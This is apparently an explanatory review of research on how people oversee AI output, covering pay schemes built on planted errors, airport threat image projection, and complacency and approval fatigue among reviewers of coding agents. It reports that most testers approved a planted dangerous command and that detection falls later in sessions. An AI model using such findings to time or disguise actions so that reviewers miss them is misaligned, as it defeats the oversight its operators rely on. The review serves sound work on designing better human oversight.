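If every extra pound is worth the same to the reviewer, this is C × log(1/p), which grows far more slowly than 1/p as the AI's error rate p falls. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but log(1/p) only triples. Still, log(1/p) grows without limit as p approaches zero.

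The second theorem's proof requires one fixed pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who changes the rule as the AI improves can do better, for instance by paying only for flawless batches. In the simple version of the model, a bonus of about 7.9 for ten correct outputs out of ten sustains e = 0.5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. A bonus of about 82 for 100 correct outputs out of 100 does the same when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. Expected pay is about 0.5 per output in both cases. But the batches have to get longer as errors get rarer, and the employer has to repeat the reviewers' job by verifying every output in them.

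### Paying for planted errors

Under Yin and colleagues' scheme, the employer replaces the AI's output with a wrong one with probability ρ, and pays a bonus b each time the reviewer corrects one of these plants. The reviewer knows ρ and b but not which outputs are plants, so they have to decide how carefully to check each output before finding out. They choose the effort at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

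The left side is the gain from a little more effort, and the right side is its cost. The AI's error rate, p, doesn't appear. In the simple version, the equation becomes e = ρb. If one output in 20 is a plant (ρ = 0.05) and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong 10% or 1% of the time. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per output, the same amount that checking added to the reviewer's pay in the table above. The employer no longer has to pay for everything the AI gets right.

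Effort in this version depends only on the product ρb, so planting one error per 1,000 outputs and paying a bonus of 500 would produce the same effort. Real reviewers might not respond to a bonus they could so rarely earn, and with so few planted errors it would be hard to measure how well anyone was checking.

The scheme makes reviewers' effort affordable, but that effort isn't always worth paying for. Suppose each missed error costs the employer 100. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, catching half the errors saves an average of 0.50 per output, for a bonus of 0.25. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, catching half saves only 0.05, and the employer would do better to let reviewers check less. Qi and Wang (2026) reach a related conclusion with a different model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. As the AI improves, people who judge its ability correctly spend less effort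 on each project but complete more projects, and total performance rises. If people overestimate the AI, they may reduce their effort so much that performance falls as the AI improves.

In the planted-error model, reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one, so there are no false alarms. In practice, a reviewer could earn every bonus by flagging everything, unless the employer paid only for accurate corrections or deducted money for false alarms. Paying only for corrections could also lead reviewers to flag fewer errors, as workers in the emissions study did when they had to supply the right figures.

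Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on real data, including a survey taken after the 2020 US election, but with simulated annotators who chose their effort by the formula above. They combined planted errors with a method for choosing which items to label, and matched the precision of the comparison methods for roughly 70–80% less money. Their method still did better than the others when the simulated annotators responded only 25–75% as strongly as the formula predicted. These results show what would happen if people behaved roughly as the model assumes, but the simulations didn't test whether they do.

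### Estimating the missed-error rate

Planted errors also let an employer estimate how many errors reviewers miss, because it knows where the plants are. If a reviewer misses 6 of 20, the estimated missed-error rate, m, is 30%. For n plants, the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works for small samples, gives a 95% range of

(m + z²/2n ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

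| Plants | Missed | Estimate | 95% interval | Outputs reviewed, at one plant in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% | 400 |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% | 2,000 |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% | 4,000 |

At 80 outputs an hour, a reviewer would need five hours to get through 20 plants and 50 hours to get through 200. Even someone who caught all 20 might be missing up to 16% of errors. An employer would need more than 90 plants per reviewer to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one who misses 30% of errors from one who misses 50%. The interval accounts only for chance. If the plants are easier to spot than the AI's real mistakes, the measured miss rate will be too low, and adding plants will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

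Airports have long measured attention this way. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that US checkpoints would soon use a system called threat image projection. It inserts images of guns and other threats into the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote as early as 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

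*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) examined whether planted-threat scores distinguish good screeners from bad ones. The study followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months, with about one planted threat per 50 bags. If the scores reflected skill, a screener's detection rate on even days should have predicted their rate on odd days. The correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with all seven. Most screeners found nearly all the planted threats, so the differences between them were small and largely random, and a bonus based on those scores would have rewarded luck more than skill.

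A harder test worked much better. Police experts selected 64 explosive devices to test 74 hold-baggage screeners, and each device appeared in bags of eight difficulty levels. The correlation was 0.70 with one month of data and 0.94 with 16 months. The system always showed a given device in the same set of bags and in the same position, so screeners faced more comparable tests than in cabin baggage, where the software inserted threats into whatever bags passengers brought.

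The cabin screeners also differed in how often they raised an alarm when nothing had been planted, from 0% to 19% of the time, so a high detection rate could reflect a readiness to raise alarms. The hold-baggage system allowed for this by also showing bags known to be harmless. An employer could likewise show reviewers AI outputs it knows to be correct, and calculate sensitivity and criterion from their responses to these and to the planted errors.

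### Why people miss rare targets

Even a reviewer who is trying hard may miss rare errors because of the prevalence effect, which is familiar from radiology. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage at well below 1%.

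Psychologists think people may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, want stronger evidence before they report one, or look in the wrong places. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude from an experiment with 60 people that lapses of attention are the main cause. The right remedy depends on the cause. Money might persuade people to search for longer, but it would help less if they were looking in the wrong places.

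Most remedies for people missing rare targets have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied by target than when all targets earned the same reward. But a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward did.

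Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets directly in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary searches contained a T. About half the students had 50 extra searches scattered among the ordinary ones, each with a T that the screen circled after they answered. The others had a block of 50 extra searches halfway through, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches than they did without the extra searches, and false alarms stayed very rare.

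The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for either a T or an O and all the plants were of one letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at items that resembled the letter in most of the plants. They examined about as many items before giving up as they did without plants (roughly 17 of 24). If reviewers respond in the same way, planting only wrong figures may make them better at spotting wrong figures but not invented citations. Letters are much simpler than reports or code, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether a wide enough variety of plants could improve detection of a whole category.

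These students received course credit and no bonus for catching planted targets. They apparently improved because they came to expect more targets. An employer that introduced planted errors and bonuses together therefore couldn't tell whether the bonuses caused any improvement. It would need to compare reviewers who get both with reviewers who get only planted errors and reviewers who get neither.

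Planted errors also raise the overall error rate, so reviewers probably catch a larger share of errors while being measured than they would without plants. In the first experiment, scattered plants raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and one output in 20 is a plant, reviewers will see errors in about 6% of outputs. The employer must also remove every plant before release. If reviewers catch half of all errors, the plants they miss will make up 2.5% of outputs, about five times as many as the AI's own missed errors.

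### When reviewers recognise the plants

Reviewers who can tell which outputs were planted have no financial reason to check the others. Yin and colleagues accept this, and show that effort depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary-looking output was planted. In the simple version of their model, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if that probability falls from 5% to 4%, and to zero if the probability falls to zero.

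If reviewers can recognise some of the plants, the catch rate for plants can mislead the employer. Suppose they recognise half the plants at a glance and correct them all. Only about 2.6% of the remaining outputs are plants, so with a bonus of 10 the reviewers' effort falls to about 0.26. They catch all of the obvious plants and 26% of the others, which raises the catch rate for plants from 50% to 63%. The employer therefore pays more in bonuses, even though the share of real errors that reviewers catch has fallen from 50% to 26%.

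Some screeners notice that planted threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images containing planted threats from a European airport. They judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. Screeners at the airport detected 88% of planted threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would find.

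The ratings don't show how often screeners recognise a plant while working, because the raters had an hour's introduction to the flaws they were looking for and could press a button to outline the threat in red. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a University of Basel thesis, says the reliability and validity of detection rates for planted threats are poorly researched.

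Yin and colleagues suggest two ways of creating planted errors for people who review AI output. An employer can alter a correct output, which is quick but may produce mistakes that the AI would never make. It can also reuse real errors that earlier reviewers corrected. These are harder to recognise without checking, but the employer needs a stock of them. Errors that every reviewer missed would never enter that stock, so even realistic planted errors may make the missed-error rate look too low. Old errors may also stop resembling current ones when the employer updates the AI.

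### Trust and satisfaction

Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners said that threat image projection made their job more engaging. In the same research, detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't. Real threats are so rare that screeners otherwise get almost no feedback. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that regular feedback motivates people, and that more realistic images would motivate screeners further because they would take the results more seriously.

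In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, students who got feedback on the planted targets found 75% of targets, while those who didn't found 68%. But the gap was not significantly larger in the part of the experiment with planted targets than in the part without them, so some of it may reflect differences between the two groups. Planting targets improved detection of the more frequently planted letter even without feedback.

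Even if planted errors make the task more engaging, they could make the job worse in other ways. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few planted threats have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work. A bonus is gentler, but it still makes part of a reviewer's income depend on tests that the employer hides. Yin and colleagues recommend fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. Telling reviewers how many planted errors to expect would also help them judge the AI fairly. A reviewer who sees errors in 6% of outputs, and doesn't know that most are planted, may distrust a system that is right 99% of the time and start rejecting good work.

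Neither the simulations nor the letter searches measured trust in an AI or job satisfaction. The airport screeners who reported greater engagement were not earning a bonus for each threat they caught, so their reports can't show how reviewers would feel about being paid this way.

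## Attention and complacency when people supervise AI agents

Researchers have also planted errors in the work of AI agents to test the people supervising them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent that put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it.

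### Defects that passed the checks

Each participant did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a blatant defect and one with a silent defect. The blatant defect made a set of automated checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Code with the silent defect passed the same checks. Participants had to get the code to pass the checks before moving on, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee the code met every requirement.

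| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
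| Put a waiting list in order | Used a member's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rates for individual tasks are imprecise because few people did each one. For example, the 95% interval for the refund defect runs from about 47% to 91%.

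Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in how many they fixed.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how well participants thought they had checked, which they rated from 1 to 5 for confidence and for thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, returning to the instructions or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect. Fixing a defect requires both noticing it and being able to repair it, so this is a stricter test than reviewers face when they only have to reject bad work.

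Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to their effectiveness. It stayed close to 4 on every task, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained the silent defect.

This is partly because the researchers asked people how confident they were that their final code met all the requirements. Someone who never noticed a defect has no reason to be less confident than someone who repaired it. The passing checks also reassured people. One participant assumed that the solution was correct once the checks and test cases had passed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers made the same assumption about code that passed its tests.

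After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had really done. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding the bug may have led them to conclude that they had been thorough.

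The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably separated successes from failures. Time spent not typing was a better indicator, at 62% on tasks where people fixed the defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it. An employer who monitored keystrokes might therefore mistake careful reading for idleness. Successful tasks also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but this includes the time spent repairing the defect, so it doesn't show that slower checking finds more defects.

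### Why checking often failed

Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory checks.

| How far the participant got | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for instance by rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
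| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the refund task, a sensible test could miss the problem. The code ignored refunds, so tests with only ordinary charges or with a cancelled charge gave the right total. To find the problem, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total wasn't zero. Some people asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, but that helps only if the person understands what the tests cover.

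In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence of the defect. In the other nine, they had the evidence but misread it or couldn't repair the code. A bonus might persuade people to test more, but paying per test would reward rerunning the same example. More effort also may not help someone who can't interpret the result.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they recognised defects better. One participant said that the first-round results had made them suspect a trap, so the first round is probably closer to ordinary work. Even the first-round rate may overstate how many defects people would fix in ordinary work, because half of the agent's first attempts that passed the checks were wrong, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

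### Complacency, fatigue and choosing to check less

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. They note that inferring complacency only from missed errors is circular, because complacency is supposed to explain those errors. Some researchers instead compare how often a person checks the system with how often they should.

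How often people should check an agent's work depends on how much harm its errors do. Suppose an agent's code is wrong 2% of the time and a five-minute check finds half of the errors. On average, 100 checks take 500 minutes and prevent one error. Skipping the check is therefore reasonable in a job where a missed error takes an hour to repair, but complacent in one where it takes a full working week.

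One participant said they had put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. That was reasonable, since nobody was going to rely on the code. But a person who knowingly accepts some risk of error should be less confident that the work is right, and most participants who missed a defect were highly confident. Many of them apparently didn't realise how little their checks had established.

Complacency also differs from fatigue, which is a loss of capacity after sustained work. Rest should help a tired reviewer, who may look at every output and still take less in. Complacency can occur even in a rested reviewer, who is more likely to start checking properly after seeing the AI fail. Fatigue doesn't explain the overall pattern in the coding experiment, because participants did better in the second half of the session.

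There is a little evidence that attention rose after a visible failure and then faded. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. This would fit complacency, with one success enough to restore trust, but only six people were in the group that had a correct solution in between. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the blatant defect came earlier or later in the round.

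Low monitoring can't be the whole explanation either. In older research that Merritt and colleagues review, people neglected to monitor a reliable automated system mainly when they were also doing other tasks. The programmers had one task at a time and usually did check, but often checked the wrong thing.

### Measuring a tendency towards complacency

Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Merritt and colleagues developed a ten-item scale to measure this tendency, updating a 1993 questionnaire that mostly measured trust in particular technologies, such as cash machines.

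Five of the new items ask about using automation to reduce one's workload, for example whether it makes sense to delegate tasks when busy. The other five ask about monitoring, for example "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." People rate each statement from 1 to 5. Two of the monitoring items favour watching the system, so the researchers reversed their scores. A higher total therefore means less willingness to monitor.

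Merritt and colleagues tested the items on 475 online workers. In one half of the sample, the answers fell into the two groups just described, and the same pattern held in the other half. The two scores correlated at only 0.14, so people who like to delegate to automation aren't necessarily reluctant to watch it. The researchers recommend treating the two as separate scales.

To see whether the scores predicted anything, the researchers asked the same people to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would monitor the system. People with higher monitoring scores said they would watch less often (r = −0.38), and the scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in answers. One passage in the paper calls high scorers less complacent, but the wording and scoring of the items imply the opposite. The workload score was not significantly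 related to the answers.

This is weak evidence about real behaviour. Both measures came from the same people in the same survey, and a person who has just called monitoring a waste of time may want to answer consistently. Most respondents also knew automation from everyday uses such as car navigation, so professional reviewers might respond differently.

Even a well-validated score would describe a person's tendency, so it couldn't show whether they were paying attention to a particular output. The 16 programmers who fixed one silent defect and missed the other presumably had much the same general attitude to automation both times. A score might still help predict who will miss more errors over many months.

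One item is the statement that careful watching takes time away from "more important or interesting things". A reviewer who finds the work dull might agree with it, so the score may partly reflect how much reviewers like the task.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people become complacent because an AI is usually right, a better AI should make them try less hard. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each spent about an hour deciding which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew which choices were right.

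He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or perfect recommendations. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They did four practice applications alone and eight with the AI, with feedback on each, and then 32 without feedback. Everyone earned their usual hourly rate, which averaged $40.25, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

The table adds each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

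| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate because they had "fallen asleep". The evidence for lower accuracy is weak. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a 10-point scale that also factored in recruiters' confidence in each decision, but it was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

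The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate one. Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have slowed people down, perhaps because they doubted its advice. The number of clicks, which Dell'Acqua also used to measure effort, didn't differ significantly between the two AI groups.

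Recruiters didn't follow the better AI blindly either, as a summary by Jason Collins suggested. They overrode it too often, rejecting about a quarter of its recommendations, and this made their results worse. If they had accepted every recommendation, about 85% of their decisions would have been correct, roughly ten percentage points more than they achieved.

Dell'Acqua's theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes a person who makes the effort always gets the right answer. In his model, people check only when the AI leaves them unsure enough to justify the effort. A more accurate AI leaves them unsure less often, so they let more of its mistakes through. That could well happen with reviewers who are better than the AI at spotting its mistakes, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

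Every recruiter could earn the accuracy bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus kept anyone alert. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives or a more engaging task might help. He asked recruiters whether they had enjoyed the task, but the paper doesn't report their answers or relate them to accuracy.

### Approval and interruption logs

Developers of coding agents have far more data than any experimenter because the software records every permission request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

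A reviewer can approve 97% of an agent's requests and still be paying full attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A reviewer who rejects all 10, along with 20 harmless ones, approves 97% and has a missed-error rate of 0%. A reviewer who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves every dangerous one also approves 97%, but has a missed-error rate of 100%. People may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught.

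An approval rate can't show whether people understood the request. Two 2026 studies of how developers make approval decisions, *Let the Agent Do It?* and *From Delegation to Action Approval*, draw on earlier research about permission prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that showing people a request doesn't ensure that they understand it or think through the consequences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* adds that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times. It also notes that an action's effects may never appear in the finished code, so a developer who reviews the code carefully can still miss a harmful action.

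Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the figures while promoting an automated replacement for manual approval. Still, low stakes alone can't easily explain such a low catch rate.

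Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" to describe people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The fall from 17% to 5% fits that description, but it doesn't show that the testers were tired. They had seen a long run of harmless requests, which could have made them complacent. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved fastest from the start.

Many users stop approving individual actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to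 watching and stepping in when necessary. But someone who no longer gets approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention.

Independent data suggest that people do much of their supervision outside approval requests. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users in real coding sessions interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves, but the sessions where the agent wrote everything introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 0.15 in the shared sessions.

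### When more approval requests make people less safe

If attention runs out, asking for approval more often could mean that people catch fewer dangerous actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a model. An automated filter gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets low-scoring actions go ahead and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on n, the number of requests they have reviewed so far:

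Chance of a catch = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer catches everything in the first C requests. After that, their chance of a catch falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%.

Suppose the capacity is 25 and the last of 65 actions is dangerous. If the filter sends all 65 to the reviewer, the reviewer has a 20% chance of catching the dangerous one. If it lets 30 harmless actions through without review, the dangerous one is the 35th request, and the chance is 80%. But if the filter misclassifies the dangerous action as harmless, the reviewer never sees it. The best threshold balances the risk that the reviewer misses the dangerous action against the risk that the filter does.

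Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that he had labelled by hand and a language model or fixed rules had scored for risk.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the filter sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation on scored actions, which did not measure fatigue in real people. Turan acknowledges this and notes that the result follows from assuming that reviewers get worse with every request beyond their capacity. The percentages also depend on an unusually dangerous set of actions. By his labels, 83 of the 125 (66%) needed approval or blocking, so even a perfect filter would have sent that many to the reviewer. An agent doing routine work would presumably need to send a much smaller share.

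The labels themselves are debatable. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were safe.

In this model, extra requests do harm only when they are for harmless actions. Even an exhausted reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action, which is better than letting it through without review. If the filter couldn't tell dangerous actions from harmless ones at all, the best policy would be to send every action to the reviewer. An employer would therefore need to know how good its filter is before reducing the number of requests.

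The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so they would have missed most of them even with fewer requests to review. Their catch rate then fell over the session, which broadly fits the model, but complacency could produce the same decline. An experimenter could separate fatigue from complacency by giving some reviewers a break just before the dangerous request. A break should help tired reviewers but do much less for those who have come to expect every request to be harmless.

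## How tutors experienced three months of reviewing an AI assistant

Faas and colleagues followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course for a full lecture period of three months. The course gave its students an AI learning assistant and asked the tutors to review the assistant's conversations with them. This let the researchers study how people feel about reviewing AI output once it is part of their weekly job, which an hour-long experiment can't show.

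### The task and the study

The tutors were advanced students in computing subjects who also held weekly tutorials and graded exercises. The assistant helped 159 students with their exercises through a chat window.

Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week, which made at least 40 a week for the group, or 480 over twelve weeks. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant during the lecture period, so if each was a separate conversation, the tutors had to read about a fifth of them. Their written feedback on the assistant's answers didn't change later conversations straight away, because the lecturer first wanted to know whether the feedback was good enough. The researchers used it only once, in week 9, to revise the assistant's standing instructions so that it would keep explanations short and give away less of the answer in its hints.

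One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings with the teaching assistants and took notes without joining in. After weeks 6 and 12, the researchers held one-hour workshops in which tutors reflected alone, then sorted their experiences into themes in groups of four. Tutors also completed four questionnaires, the first before they heard about the reviewing task. None of the researchers helped run the course, which should have made it easier for tutors to complain.

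Tutors made many complaints at the first workshop, so the researchers redesigned the interface. From week 9, tutors could filter conversations by features such as length, save them for later, share them with the other tutors, and message students. They also received comments on their own feedback. The assistant's new instructions took effect at the same time.

### Five characteristics of good oversight work

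Faas and colleagues judged the task by five characteristics of good oversight work. Such work is stimulating, with varied and meaningful tasks. It gives reviewers mastery, so they understand the AI, their own role and how well they are doing. It is autonomous, so reviewers decide how and when to do it. It is relational, connecting them with colleagues and with the people the AI affects. It is also tolerable, with a manageable load and no conflict over who does what.

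The list comes from Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight's SMART model, a general theory of job design. Faas and other colleagues applied it to oversight in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, through workshops with four groups of experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes, focused on borderline cases or picked answers that were easy and pleasant to grade.

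Afterwards, they designed their ideal interfaces on paper. They wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other reviewers and the AI. The researchers matched these wishes to the five characteristics and derived twelve design recommendations. The workshops show what reviewers want, but meeting those wishes won't necessarily reduce the number of errors they miss. For instance, a reviewer who grades the most pleasant answers first may never reach the ones the AI got wrong.

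### What changed and what didn't

| Characteristic | What the questionnaire asked about | Tutors' ratings after the interface changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Hard thinking, problems with no obvious answer, variety of skills | Varied more from tutor to tutor |
| Mastery | Information about one's performance, feedback from the team, clear goals | Rose for seven tutors, stayed level for one |
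| Autonomous | Freedom over the order of work, decisions and methods | Remained high |
| Relational | Effects on other people's lives, chances to get to know others | Fell or stayed level for seven tutors |
| Tolerable | Freedom from pressure, conflicting expectations and interference with home life | Fell somewhat over the lecture period |

Six tutors described reviewing as repetitive in the first workshop and all eight did in the second, using words such as "boring" and "like a chore". In the weekly meetings, they mentioned this less and less. The questionnaires showed no clear difference in stimulation between reviewing and the rest of the tutoring job, but this may be because none of the three questions about stimulation covers repetitiveness.

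Seven tutors valued the filter, which let them concentrate on the conversations they found most interesting. Choosing conversations makes the work less dull, but it also changes which errors tutors can find. If they choose long or unusual conversations, they may overlook a mistake that the assistant repeats in short, routine ones. An employer also can't tell from their feedback how often the assistant goes wrong overall. The employer could avoid both problems by letting reviewers choose some conversations and assigning the rest at random.

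Mastery changed the most clearly. Between weeks 5 and 9 it rose for only one tutor, although people usually feel more capable with practice. After the redesign, it rose for seven and fell for none. If each rating had been as likely to fall as to rise, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Something probably improved, but the cause is unclear because the study had no control group. All the changes were introduced together, and tutors had gained several more weeks of experience. They may also have wanted to be kind about features the researchers had built for them.

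The most likely cause is the inbox where tutors received comments on their feedback, since two of the three mastery questions are about whether people get information on their performance. One tutor valued these comments but wanted them more often and in real time.

Tutors rated their autonomy highly and said little about it in the workshops. Although they could choose which goals to pursue and develop their own guidelines, they still found the task dull.

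The workload was manageable, but tutors questioned whether the reviewing was worth the effort. One said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Tutors' ratings of how tolerable the work was fell slightly, which Faas and colleagues attribute partly to this doubt. They also note that tutors had more work of every kind, including in their own courses, towards the end of the semester.

### Why relatedness didn't rise

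The sharing feature was popular. Tutors used it to pass on interesting or funny conversations, and one said it created "a sense of community". But seven of the eight rated the task either as relational as before or less so.

Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature raised tutors' expectations. At first, tutors may not have minded that reviewing was solitary, because teaching gave them enough contact with people. Once they had seen that reviewing could be sociable, they noticed how much was still missing, especially contact with students. They could send students messages, but the conversations were anonymous and students couldn't reply. In the second workshop, some tutors suggested extending the sharing feature to students.

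This explanation is plausible, but there is a simpler one. The questionnaire measured relatedness with only two questions. One was whether the results of the task are likely to significantly affect other people's lives, and sharing a funny conversation with a colleague wouldn't change that. The other was about chances to get to know other people, which the tutors already had because they met every week. Some had also been sharing anonymised conversations privately before the feature existed. The tutors could therefore like the feature and have no reason to change either answer.

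Eight people and about three weeks of use are not enough to rule out either explanation. To test the first, researchers could ask tutors at the end to rate the early weeks again. If expectations had risen, tutors would rate those weeks lower than they did at the time. Giving the sharing feature to only half of a larger group would also show whether it lowered ratings.

### Seeing that feedback matters

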